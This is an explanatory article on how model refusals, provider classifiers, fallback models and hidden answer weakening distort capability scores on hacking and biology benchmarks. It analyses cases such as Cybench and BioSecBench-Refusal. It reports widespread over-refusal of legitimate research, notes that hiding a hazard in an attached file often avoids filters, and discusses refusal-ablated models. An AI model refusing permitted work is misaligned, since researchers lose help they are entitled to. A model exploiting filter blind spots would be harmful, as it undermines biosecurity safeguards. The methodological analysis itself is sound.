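# Refusals and safeguard interventions in AI evaluations

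## What refusals and safeguard interventions are

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, usually lets it attempt each one several times, and reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate measures ability only if the model tries to complete the tasks. But the companies that sell access to the leading models train them to decline dangerous requests, and run filters that stop such requests before or after the model processes them. These safeguards do not turn off automatically for testers. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was tested on a hacking benchmark called Cybench, all 117 attempts ended in a refusal before the model had used any tools. The paper attributes the resulting score of 0% to policy filters rather than a lack of skill.

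Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks from hacking competitions. Each task hides a string of text, the flag, in a practice system, and the competitor has to break in, break a cipher or take a program apart to find it. Here the competitor is an agent, a model that works in a loop, choosing a command, reading the output and then choosing the next command. A program called a harness, or scaffold, runs the loop and gives the model its instructions and tools. Each run at a task is an attempt, and the full record of the run is a transcript.

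A low score may only mean that the tester asked badly, so testers work on elicitation, which means using better tools, prompts and other methods to get a model's best performance. That work is wasted if a filter blocks the request. Developers can avoid much of this problem in their own tests by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not given refusal training. Outside testers mostly get the deployed system, which is the model plus its filters, standing instructions, account rules and the product around it.

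Safeguard evaluations measure refusals directly, checking whether a system withholds harmful help and still gives legitimate help. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, so that a model cannot come top by refusing everything. It covers only harms that almost everybody condemns. Biology needs finer distinctions, and the 542 prompts of BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, include a middle tier of risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. This variation is useful information in a safeguard evaluation, but it is a nuisance in a capability evaluation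 because the score can change when the model's skill has not.

### The path of a request

Suppose a harness sends a commercial model the first message of a capture-the-flag task, which points the model to a web server and asks it to find the flag. The harness sends the message from someone's account through the provider's API, the interface that programs use to reach a model.

The safeguards a user meets can depend on their account. OpenAI lists three levels of access for GPT-5.5: the default, a level for verified defensive work, and a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised jobs such as authorised penetration testing (attacking a client's systems to find security flaws). OpenAI reports that vetted defenders get fewer classifier refusals, though things like credential theft are still blocked. Accounts can also lose access to a model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that accounts flagged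 by the company's checks could regain access to the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted-access programme. Anthropic uses different model names for different levels of safeguards. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. A tester's records may not show which level of access applied. Kassianik and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before and after their account passed a verification check, and their logs do not record which status applied.

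Next, a safety classifier checks the request. This is a separate and usually smaller AI system that looks for possible misuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Text that no user typed can therefore trigger a block. This seems especially important for agents, since much of what an agent reads is the output of its own commands. An attempt could run for forty steps and then stop because the agent opened a file full of attack code.

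In one version of the mechanism, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow, and trains classifiers on artificial examples generated from it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, screens all traffic. The probe sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which uses more compute and reads the request and the answer together. The probe can be set to flag traffic readily, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. Over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

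That figure can't be carried over to a hacking test. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of likely benign but blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Ordinary traffic rarely comes near the margin, but a benchmark made entirely of hacking tasks may lie wholly inside or beyond it.

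If no filter intervenes, the model itself decides how to respond, and its training may steer it towards something other than full compliance or refusal. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained models to give what it calls safe completions, the most helpful answers that stay within safety limits. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which might come from someone planning a July 4th party or someone building a bomb. A careful general answer is a reasonable compromise when a person asks, but it gets no credit on a task that requires one exact string.

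A safeguard then checks the model's answer. Where one classifier reads both the prompt and the answer, as in Anthropic's newer design, "input classifier" and "output classifier" refer to two points at which the same system can act. A block may come before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. If it comes partway through, developers should discard the partial answer, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

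Anthropic's API returns a block as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and, if the block came early, no content. A harness that checks only for errors would log an early block as an empty turn and continue. Kassianik and colleagues built their harness in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and it ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected. Another harness might retry. Inspect can also pass a blocked request to a substitute model. If every model in the chain declines, the recorded stop reason is "content_filter", according to the institute's documentation.

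The last part is the grader, the rule or program that scores the attempt. Cybench's grader checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag's text. If it doesn't, the attempt fails, whether the agent worked for two hours or never received the question. A related measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, so a task with nine refusals and one success counts as solved at k = 10. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a case study in which agents built on nine models made 6,390 attempts at capture-the-flag tasks. Pass rates alone would not have shown that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and that another set off the provider's policy detector in 30%.

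### The kinds of intervention

An explicit model refusal is the easiest kind to recognise because the model writes that it will not do the task. A provider block can look similar, but the provider's classifier makes the decision. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) call this an API refusal in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a biology benchmark, and detected such filters at all four providers they tested. They note that a block pre-empts the model's reasoning, so a blocked attempt does not show what the model would have chosen. Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason for model refusals and provider blocks. Anthropic directs developers to a separate category field, which names the classifier that fired but can be empty.

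A test harness can itself trigger a block. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic lists common triggers, such as a scratchpad section in the prompt or a "reasoning" field in a tool's input. Test harnesses often contain such instructions for reasons unrelated to hacking or biology.

Partial refusals are harder to define. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated lower-than-expected capture-the-flag results and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous", or stopping halfway. They count a refusal as partial if the agent shows some reluctance but still makes meaningful progress. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biology agents, counts a partial answer that cites safety concerns as a refusal, so the two studies could classify the same transcript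 differently.

In an indirect refusal, the model avoids or abandons the task without saying that it declines. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes several Cybench attempts in which OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b gave high-level advice on how to find the flag but never took the steps itself. The report calls this a "soft refusal". The term has a different meaning in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from students defending networks in a competition, where it covers denials, often explicit ones, that come with an explanation or a deflection, such as advice to consult a professional.

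Fallback sends a flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one. Currently, cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifiers flag go to Claude Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's apps switch models by default, but API customers have to set this up themselves. The same request may therefore get a weaker model's answer in the app and no answer in a test that uses the API without fallback. After a fallback, later turns in the conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour without the marker that normally shows the switch, so testers have to check the model name on the response. Evaluators have scored the substitute's answers in different ways. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted them towards Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal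 as a failure.

In the last kind, the provider weakens an answer without telling the user. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its system card (the developer's technical and safety document) disclosed such a measure for requests about building frontier language models. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness by altering prompts, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights, and that users would not see this. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised after an outcry, and Willison reports that such requests would instead fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* has a note about the change, dated 11 June, two days after the launch. Hidden weakening is the worst case for an evaluator because the transcript would show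 no sign of it.

| Intervention | Trace in the transcript | What a flag-checking grader records |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model refusal | A message that declines the task | Failure |
| Partial refusal | Some steps taken, others declined | Usually failure; a pass if the agent finds the flag anyway |
| Indirect refusal | General advice, side activities or an early stop | Failure |
| Provider block | A special stop reason, with empty or cut-off content | Failure, unless a later try succeeds |
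| Fallback | Another model's name on some responses | Pass or failure, under the name of the model on test |
| Answer weakened without notice | None | Whatever the weaker answer earns |

An affected attempt is one in which a model refusal, provider block or fallback occurred. To find affected attempts in thousands of transcripts, testers use scanners, which are automated checks that search for a pattern with fixed rules or a language model.

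### Why cybersecurity and biology

Requests in both fields can be dual use, meaning that the same request can come from someone doing good or someone doing harm. Anthropic prohibits some cybersecurity uses outright, including ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, because it judges them far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it count as benign. Penetration testing, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and similar work are harder to classify. Security professionals do these things every day, but Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block them until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

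Capture-the-flag tasks fall in this blocked area. They involve getting into a system by unexpected means, but they are harmless because somebody built the target for practice. An evaluator can state this in the prompt, but an attacker could make the same claim.

Biology has the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form, because useful work may require making the dangerous thing first. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to produce a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both examples are from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

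The wording of a request may even suggest the opposite of its actual risk. Wintermute and colleagues publish two sample tasks from their benchmark. In one, a user wants to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. In the other, a user wants ordinary laboratory advice on producing and purifying a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is a toxin. A filter that reacts to alarming words would block the first request and allow the second.

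## How refusals changed cybersecurity results

In a July 2026 study, Kassianik and colleagues measured how much security work different models could do per dollar. They ran every model in the same harness, limited spending on each attempt, and compared success with cost. Although the study wasn't designed to examine refusals, several of the newest models refused so often that their rankings on the hacking tasks depended more on refusals than on skill or cost.

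### The July 2026 runs

The hacking tasks were the 39 challenges of Cybench. Each model tried each challenge three times, for a total of 117 attempts per model. The agent could run shell commands and Python code and submit up to three answers. For most models, an attempt that cost more than $2.10 was stopped and counted as a failure.

An attempt also ended at the first refusal. The harness counted a refusal when the provider sent a content-filter signal, or when the model sent a message that called no tool and used a stock phrase of apology, inability or policy. The paper describes the phrase check as a heuristic, and it might misclassify an agent's message about a broken server as a refusal. Such false alarms were probably rare, because DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and has no refusals in the results. A bigger limitation is that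 the refusal counts combine the two signs, so for most models they do not separate model refusals from provider blocks.

The defensive tasks came from Boss of the SOC, a public competition in which players do the work of a security operations centre. The agents had to search a fictional company's logs and answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Three runs of each question make 93 attempts. A correct answer earns points, minus a penalty for any hints shown after wrong answers. On these tasks, the authors counted a refusal wherever it appeared in the transcript, even if the agent went on to answer correctly. On Cybench, they counted refusals only in failed attempts.

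In the table, the defensive score is the share of the 10,300 available points.

| Model | Cybench refusals (of 117) | Cybench pass rate | Mean tool calls on Cybench | Defensive refusals (of 93) | Defensive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 5 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 1.4 | 0 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 15.7 | 0 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 34.4 | 0 | 83.7% |
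| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 20.6 | 0 | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 23.8 | 2 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 144.7 | 0 | 73.0% |

The study's Cybench pass rates reflect refusals as well as hacking skill, because every refusal is scored as a failure. DeepSeek v4 Flash's pass rate was 77 points higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored far below Terra and Luna, smaller models from the same family. The authors attribute Sol's lower score relative to Terra and Luna to the smaller models' weaker guardrails. Among OpenAI's models, refusals account for all 106 of Sol's failures, 39 of Terra's 40 and all seven of GPT-5.5's, but only 10 of Luna's 24.

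Sol averaged only 1.4 tool calls per attempt, so most of its refusals must have come at or near the start. These early refusals also distort the cost figures. The whole Sol run cost $1.55, against $42.47 for GPT-5.5, and Sol's cost per solved challenge, 42 cents, is the lowest in the main comparison. Because refusing costs little, ranking models by cost can favor those that refuse.

Both models refused far less often on the defensive tasks. Sol refused none of them and earned 91.4% of the points, three days after it had refused 106 hacking attempts. Fable refused 5 of 93 attempts, after refusing all 117 hacking attempts. The safeguards seem to have reacted to the kind of work rather than to security as a subject. However, the defensive scores are an imperfect measure of skill because the competition is old and its material is public. Given only the text of each question and no tools, Sol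 still earned 50.5% of the points, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Fable earned 14.6% this way, so memory explains much less of its score.

The logs mark all 117 of Fable's Cybench attempts as content-filtered, which suggests that the provider blocked them, although Anthropic's API gives the same stop reason when the model itself declines. The run took place on 13 July, soon after Fable 5 returned from a withdrawal forced by US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had prompted the controls. The 0% score therefore describes Fable 5 as Anthropic served it through the API that month, without fallback to another model. In Anthropic's own apps, the blocked requests would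 have gone to Opus 4.8, which scored 76.2% on the same challenges.

### The same models after verification

The authors' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification around 20 July, and on 23 July they ran the three GPT-5.6 models again.

| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | Defensive score before | Defensive score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
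| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

The paper's table of later runs lists scores and API errors but not refusals, though the scores limit how many refusals there could have been. Sol solved 102 of its 117 attempts and failed 15. If refusals were again counted only among failures, Sol had at most 15, down from 106. By the same reasoning, Terra had at most 17, down from 39. So refusals fell sharply, and Sol's earlier score of 9.4% was a very poor measure of its skill.

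Judging Sol by the attempts that got through the first time would also have been a mistake. It solved all 11 of them, but failed about one attempt in eight once most of the refusals were gone. The attempts that get past a filter may well be the easier ones, or the ones that look least like an attack.

The cause of the change is less certain. Kassianik and colleagues avoid attributing the differences solely to verification. They call the later runs observational because the account's status was not the only thing that changed. OpenAI may have altered its filters or the way it serves the models between the earlier and later runs.

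The defensive scores support this caution. All three fell by 12 to 14 points, even though the models had not refused any of these tasks before verification. Verification should not make a model worse at searching logs, so something else probably changed between the runs, and it could have affected the Cybench scores too. The share of questions that the agents eventually got right fell by only 5 to 8 points, so hint penalties after wrong first answers may account for part of the loss. Luna's drop on Cybench is only eight attempts and could be chance.

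Verification still seems by far the most likely explanation for most of Sol's gain. The gain is 78 points, much larger than any of the unexplained changes and in the opposite direction, and verified accounts are supposed to be blocked less often. But we cannot tell from these runs how much the access tier alone affected the scores, or whether a higher tier would have raised them further. To find out, an evaluator would need to run verified and unverified accounts on the same days.

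### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so they allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on cybersecurity with all safeguards off.

Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber tests, and on most interfaces Fable then falls back to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that the two models' performance on such tasks is "nearly identical". If so, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguards reduce cybersecurity performance for Fable users who have fallback.

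| Test | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that end in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| ProgramBench | Hidden tests that a rebuilt program passes | 84–93% | 79–88% |

In the Firefox test, the agent gets a set of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into a working exploit. Falling back to the substitute model would lower the score by nearly 80 points on this test and by less than 6 on CyberGym. The loss depends on how much worse the substitute is than the main model at the task, so a single average for the safeguards' effect on scores would not be very informative.

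Anthropic also ran ExploitBench with Fable's safeguards in place, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, whereas in the July Cybench runs every Fable attempt ended before the first command. Anthropic says it weighted its classifiers' training data towards longer tasks done by agents because these make widespread abuse possible. Whatever caused the delay, a tester who read only the opening of each ExploitBench transcript could have missed most of the interventions.

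ProgramBench tests programming rather than hacking. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to large systems such as the database SQLite. The agent has no internet access and cannot use a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code. More than 248,000 automated tests across the benchmark check whether the rebuilt programs behave like the originals. Anthropic left out 34 tasks with unreliable tests and scored Mythos 5 on the other 166. The ranges in the table cover runs of one to five episodes, each with up to a million tokens of text.

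Anthropic gave no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because the model's cyber classifiers block attempts to reconstruct what a compiled program does. This task is similar to looking for flaws in software without its source code. Customers comparing coding models would therefore find a strong score for Mythos 5, which most of them could not use, but no score for Fable 5, the version available to them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to publish both versions' scores on every test, along with how often each test triggered a safeguard.

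Anthropic did publish all of this for one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 coding tasks that the agent does through a command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, and 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. If the flagged attempts had been a random fifth of the total, and Opus had done as well on them as it did overall, Fable would have scored about 87%. The gap between 87% and 84.3% may be noise. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than the rest, or Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through a task.

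The effect on this benchmark persisted in the next release. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and that Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards in a footnote to its table.

### Open models that refuse less

Outside researchers usually cannot turn off a commercial model's safeguards, but if a model's weights are downloadable, they can compare the official version with one modified to refuse less. David and Gervais (2026) did this with four pairs of models in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They wrote 30 small tasks about code with planted flaws, six of each type: finding a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it can be triggered, checking a fix, and writing a report. Both versions in each pair had the same tools and budgets.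 The main comparison used 150 attempts per version, and every pair was also given a set of ordinary coding tasks as a control.

With two models from Google's Gemma 4 family, the modified versions did much better than the official ones. The larger modified model succeeded in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the official version, and the smaller one in 10.7%, compared with 0%. The transcripts of the larger pair contain no refusals, so refusals do not explain that pair's gap. The larger official model named the right parts of the code in its answer about half as often as the modified one. Telling it that the work was authorised and defensive did not help, and it failed all 50 attempts under that prompt on a subset of ten tasks.

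The control tasks make the gap even harder to interpret. David and Gervais had set four conditions for attributing a gap to the effect of safety training on security work specifically. One was that ordinary coding should not show a comparable gap. Both Gemma pairs failed this condition because the modified versions were also much better at ordinary coding.

In the other two pairs, the modified version did worse. Success fell from 5.3% to 2.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a difference small enough to be chance, and from 3.3% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The modified Llama had trouble using its tools, with 124 of its 150 attempts labelled as tool failures. Modifying a model to refuse less can evidently change much else about it, for better or worse, so this comparison is weaker evidence about safeguards than the one between Fable and Mythos, which have the same weights. These models were also far less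 capable than the commercial ones. None of them solved any task that required triggering a flaw or checking a fix, so those tasks could not show whether safeguards lower scores.

### Trusted access and the newest models

Researchers who want to use the leading models for security work now usually go through verification, as Kassianik and colleagues did. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to organisations that protect the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program, which was for other vetted users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that the second programme would have three tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and those that qualify face less blocking and get access to models including Mythos 5.1.

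In the same announcement, Anthropic writes that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and it names Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Fable 5.1. In July, testers could avoid most refusals by testing Opus 4.8, which refused only 5 of 117 Cybench attempts. Choosing an Opus model over Fable may no longer help much unless the account has been verified.

In November, Anthropic again released one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's changed safeguards blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers them as strong as the previous model's.

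The drop in false alarms may not raise scores on hacking benchmarks proportionally. Anthropic said in October that it was working to reduce false alarms on secure coding. If most of the drop came from that work, ordinary programmers would notice it, but capture-the-flag tasks could be blocked about as often as before. Either way, a difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on a security test could come from the filters as easily as from the model.

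OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses more advanced security tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is usable. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench require these exploits, so running such a benchmark on the standard release would probably measure little except refusals. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a small group of testers had full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

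Verified access may not restore Astra's scores as fully as it seems to have restored GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at avoiding refusals of harmless requests, but that result covers many kinds of requests. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says it trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests more reliably. A provider can relax its filters for verified accounts, but that alone would not remove refusals that come from the model's training.

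## How refusals changed biology results

The July Cybench counts combined model refusals with provider blocks. BioSecBench-Refusal, a biology benchmark published the same month by Wintermute and colleagues, counts the two separately. Wintermute and colleagues found that provider filters caused most of the refusals, and that most of the systems they tested refused legitimate research more often than tasks with a hidden hazard.

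### Routine research and hidden hazards

Fourteen specialists wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. They adapted the 61 routine tasks from analyses in published research, and each includes a reference to a paper for which it would have been useful. Many of these tasks contain words that could trigger a filter, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion". The other 46 tasks are fictional and hazardous. Their wording avoids obvious warning signs, so an agent has to analyse the attached data, such as a sequence file, to notice the danger. Of the two sample tasks described earlier, the cobra-toxin request is routine and the protein-production request is hazardous.

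The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. They ran each Claude and GPT model in two harnesses, its company's own coding tool and one called PI. They ran the Grok and Gemini models only in PI. They ran every task three times with each of the 16 pairings of model and harness, for 5,136 runs in total. About a tenth of the runs left no usable record. They counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be a little higher than reported.

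Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, with Claude Opus models refusing most often on both. A run counted as accepted if the agent tried to answer, regardless of the answer's quality, so these rates don't measure skill at biology.

Some of the routine refusals may be reasonable. The authors do not consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, and they treat a refusal as a sign of strictness rather than an error. But journals had already published this kind of work, so a system that refuses it applies a stricter standard than peer review.

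### Filters and models

OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts at routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's authors, writes of bioengineering with the leading models in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration" (LatchBio, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*).

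The 4% refusal rate probably understates how often GPT-5.5 would refuse without the filter. The filter let through about 60% of the attempts, and the model refused roughly one in 15 of those. The blocked tasks were presumably the more alarming ones, so the model might have refused many of them too.

The split between the layers is less certain for Claude, which accounts for eight of the 16 pairings. Wintermute and colleagues count every Anthropic response with the stop reason "refusal" as a provider block, though some may be refusals by the model itself. The finding that filters dominate is therefore better supported for OpenAI's models than for the Claude models, which refused the most.

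A separate set of runs tested whether a model could recognise the hidden hazards if it had a chance to think about them. In these runs, the agents judged the tasks instead of doing them. The agent had to accept or refuse each task and give reasons from a fixed list. A refusal of a hazardous task counted as correct only if at least one of the agent's reasons matched one that a human reviewer had chosen.

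GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were just asked to do the work. The percentages are consistent with a total of 138 attempts (46 tasks, three runs each), which would make the gain only two to nine attempts. The paper calls the estimates preliminary because provider filters were still blocking many of the requests before the agents could judge them.

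Asking GPT-5.5 for a judgement also seems to have made it more suspicious of legitimate work. In the PI harness, it refused 20% of the routine tasks itself, and the filter blocked another 40%. If its 4% refusal rate in the ordinary runs is a fair comparison, that is about 30 more refusals of routine work and at most nine more hazards caught. Reasoning may well help a model find dangers that a filter misses, but these runs are weak evidence that it helps a model tell dangerous work from safe work.

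### What this does to a score

Suppose two systems would each complete 80% of the routine tasks if they never refused, and that refusals were unrelated to task difficulty. A system that refused 7% of its attempts, the lowest rate in the benchmark, would score about 74%, while one that refused 74%, the highest rate, would score about 21%. Refusals alone could therefore produce a gap of more than 50 points between equally skilled systems. GPT-5.5 could have scored at most 56% on the routine tasks, even if it had been correct every time it didn't refuse.

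We can make the opposite mistake with a safeguard score and give a system too much credit for its refusals. A system that refused 62% of the hazardous tasks would seem fairly good at spotting concealed dangers if we looked only at those tasks. But a filter that blocked requests at random would also refuse some hazardous tasks, and it would refuse the same share of routine ones. Most of the pairings did worse than a random filter, because they refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Many of their refusals of hazardous tasks were probably right by luck, because something other than the hidden danger set off the filter. The ordinary runs can't show how often this happened, since a blocked agent gives no reasons.

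### Wording or subject

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. Their main evidence is that refusal rates on the two sets of tasks rise and fall together across the 16 pairings, with a correlation of 0.91.

The correlation doesn't establish much by itself. If every provider had a filter that assessed the biology perfectly, and the providers differed only in how much risk they accepted, the strict ones would refuse more of both sets and the two rates would still be correlated. The 16 pairings are also far from independent, because they involve only four providers and several of the pairings presumably share a filter.

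Routine tasks drew more refusals than hazardous ones, the opposite of what should happen with a filter that can recognize biological hazards. The benchmark's design makes this result likely, because its routine tasks contain alarming vocabulary and its hazardous tasks don't. A filter that stops a request before the agent opens the attached file can check only the request's text, so it could not have detected a hazard in the file. The results do show that hiding a hazard in a data file often avoids a refusal.

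These results don't show whether the filters react to particular words or to whole subjects. A request about cobra toxin contains the word "toxin", but it also concerns toxicology, which Anthropic restricts on its strongest models. The gap between refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks also widened as the biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. Biosafety levels are the standard grades of laboratory containment, and work at higher levels involves more dangerous organisms with more alarming names, so this result fits either explanation. A tester could separate the two by keeping the biology of each task fixed and changing only the wording.

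### Refusals near the boundary of risk

BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 biology prompts, gives some reason to doubt that keywords alone explain refusals. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, varied the tone and framing of the prompts so that a model couldn't do well by reacting to words like "weaponization". They tested 52 models ten times on each prompt. The models should answer 144 of the prompts, and 60 of those are close to the boundary of risk. These 60 cover subjects such as virus biology, pathogen evolution and the history of biological weapons, but ask only for harmless information. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

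Most of the models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more, even though its provider's filter had blocked 40% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. If the filter reacted only to words like "pathogen", it should have blocked many of the harmless prompts too.

The exceptions were mainly Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Marshall and colleagues list the prompts that each of these two models refused in at least seven of ten tries.

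| Model | Refused, close to the boundary (of 60) | Refused, other biology (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

Both models refused prompts near the boundary at least three times as often as prompts about other biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes this to misjudgements at the edge of risk rather than blanket refusal. That seems to fit the overall pattern, but the refusals of ordinary biology are not negligible. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering, none of which should pose any direct biosecurity risk.

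The refusals also don't track risk closely among the dangerous prompts. On the 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Sonnet 4.6. But nearly every model did badly on one high-risk theme, left unnamed in the paper for safety. By my count from the paper's results, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts on that theme, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered six.

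The two benchmarks also differ on which requests a model should refuse. Of BioTIER's 398 prompts, 149 are about legitimate research that somebody could misuse. One asks for help with a virus-growing experiment that has gone wrong, a request a working virologist might well make. Under BioTIER, a model should refuse it unless the user is a verified researcher. In BioSecBench-Refusal, a similar request based on a published study could count as routine.

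This may explain much of the contrast in GPT-5.5's results. The model refused between half and two thirds of BioTIER's 398 high-risk and dual-use prompts, so a 40% block rate is unsurprising if many routine tasks resemble the dual-use ones. Task length could matter too, since BioTIER consists of single questions, while an agent can trigger a filter at any step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives BioTIER results for the newer model Beam, describes the benchmark as a measure of refusals under one specified policy for general users. Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 prompts, but that figure doesn't show how the model would respond to a scientist whose work the policy restricts.

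### Changes within weeks

SecureBio reran four of the models on 2 July with the same prompts and grading. The first runs were on 11 or 12 May, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which SecureBio first tested on 28 May.

| Model | Refusal rate in May | Refusal rate in July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

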